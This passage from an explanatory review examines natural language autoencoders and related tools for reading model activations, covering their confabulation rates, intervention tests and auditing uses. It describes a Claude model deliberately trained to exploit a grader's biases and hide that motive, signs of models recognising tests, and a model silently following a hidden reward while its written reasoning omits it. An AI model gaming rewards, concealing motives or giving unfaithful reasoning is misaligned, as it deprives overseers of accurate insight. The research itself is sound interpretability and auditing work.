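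Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deleted single statements from real descriptions. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false statements, deleting those on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

Rewarding low reconstruction error can also fail to reward useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward.

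### How many of the statements are true?

Researchers can check a description's statements about the input text against the text itself. Anthropic's team found that its NLAs produced false statements about the input "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about names or quotations. For one prompt about a hungry rabbit, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

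Lek and colleagues, who do not work for Anthropic, measured the rate for four NLAs that the company had released for other developers' models. One language model used only the descriptions to answer questions about the original texts, such as their topic or tense. The same model separately compared each statement with the text:

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Statements unsupported or contradicted by the text |
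|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 76% |

A statement counts as unsupported in the last column if the text neither confirms nor contradicts it, so the column may include correct guesses about what comes next and is not a rate of outright falsehood. Even so, a reader can't trust the details. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

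When Lek's group trained its own NLAs on three models with the same method, the share of unsupported statements rose as the reconstructions improved, whereas Anthropic reported a flat rate for Claude. The group then changed the reconstructor to learn the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of one best guess. With this change, 61% to 73% of statements were unsupported, compared with 78% to 84% for the standard method, and the descriptions were about as useful.

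In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. This made the verbalizer's descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague instead.

All of these checks test statements about the input. A statement about what the model was planning or suspecting has no text to check it against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes, especially those that recur at several nearby words, but they tested this advice only on statements about the input.

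### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations

The descriptions contain information about particular texts. Lek's group tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model had to identify who lent the book, using a description of either the right text or the other text in the pair. After a few hundred rounds of training, it typically gave the correct answer 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right description as with the other one. The test resembles exchanging brain scans within a category, because a description that mentioned only a book and a loan would give no advantage.

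Anthropic's researchers ran five kinds of test in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The team points out that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five, so the tests don't show that NLAs reveal anything new.

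Interventions provide stronger evidence. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and a house, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's activation. When the change was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

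NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

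Anthropic's team has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention it. The team found these signs more often in tests than in ordinary use.

The largest practical test used a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA also helped when the auditor could search all of the training data. It didn't help when the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, because the auditor then quickly found the documents that had taught the model about the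 biases.

The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the model being investigated, so its own parameters contained the hidden knowledge. It may have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. This possibility need not matter to an auditor, since the discovery is correct either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a description shows what the model was thinking at a particular word.

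### Do descriptions add anything to the input?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target model into a second model that has not been trained for the task. LIT trains the second model to answer questions about activations. Earlier researchers had tested both methods by having the target model read a country's name, then asking the second model questions such as which currency the country uses.

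Li's group gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1, this approach and LIT each answered 64% of the questions correctly, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With another model, Ministral, the text alone did better than either method. The group also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. On most tasks, this worked about as well as LIT. A method can therefore pass these tests by recovering the target model's input text and answering from the second model's general knowledge.

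To separate the information held by the two models, the researchers trained the target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the target's activations. The researchers then trained the second model, but not the target, on a larger set of such facts. LIT now gave answers matching those facts 12% to 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck explains some of the matches, but probably not the highest scores.

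These experiments did not test NLAs. LIT answers a specific question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a question gives a model material for inventing an answer. An NLA is given no question, and Russian appeared in the descriptions without anyone asking about it.

Activation oracles, which also answer questions about activations, have had mixed results. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle predicted the next and previous words in a model's reasoning better than a language model given the same text. But it scored only 0.55 at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give, when guessing would score 0.5. On politically sensitive topics, it answered more readily when the researchers gave it no activations.

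Bazzani and Mossing offer the best evidence that NLAs can add something. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge the age of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the texts. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't produce when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the texts alone. An NLA may therefore reveal information in a weak model's activations that a stronger reader could already get from the text. Mossing also helped develop the original NLAs, so this is not an independent assessment.

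### Predicting what would change an answer

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do if the input were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with mistakes and oddities that models produced in ordinary use. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because the variable names "max" and "min" misled it. When the researchers renamed the variables "a" and "b", it misdescribed the code in only one of 30 attempts.

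The researchers collected many such edits, including plausible ones that made little difference. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, Opus could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions for either target model. The result was the same when other companies' models made the predictions.

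This negative result is notable because some of the researchers had also developed NLAs. The tools improved some of Opus's predictions, but they misled it on others, which offset the gains. When part of the input caused a behaviour, the NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both, but they explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A description can be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining why the model acted as it did, a distinction that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also makes in its title.

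In this test, Opus could only read the activations, not change them, so the result isn't evidence against interventions like the one with the rabbit. It also doesn't contradict the auditing result, since finding a deliberately implanted motive is a different task from predicting the effect of a small edit.

### A model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes much less computation than running an NLA, which produces hundreds of words for every activation and becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 words or word fragments. The written steps can also be part of the model's computation, because they become input for the text it generates next.

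A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a maths problem for which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, in its written reasoning and then gave 48. The model can also leave out what influenced its answer. In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions made odd answers more common. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

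*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) compared 62 models from eight families by changing the input and checking whether the models' explanations reflected the change. Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a model's visible reasoning often did not make the cause of an unexpected behaviour easy to predict.

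Training can improve models' reports about their own behaviour, though perhaps less than early results suggested. Researchers often plant a hint in a question and train the model to report when the hint changed its answer. Karvonen's group cites a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which one method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. The group instead trained models to predict whether each edit in its own collection would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.
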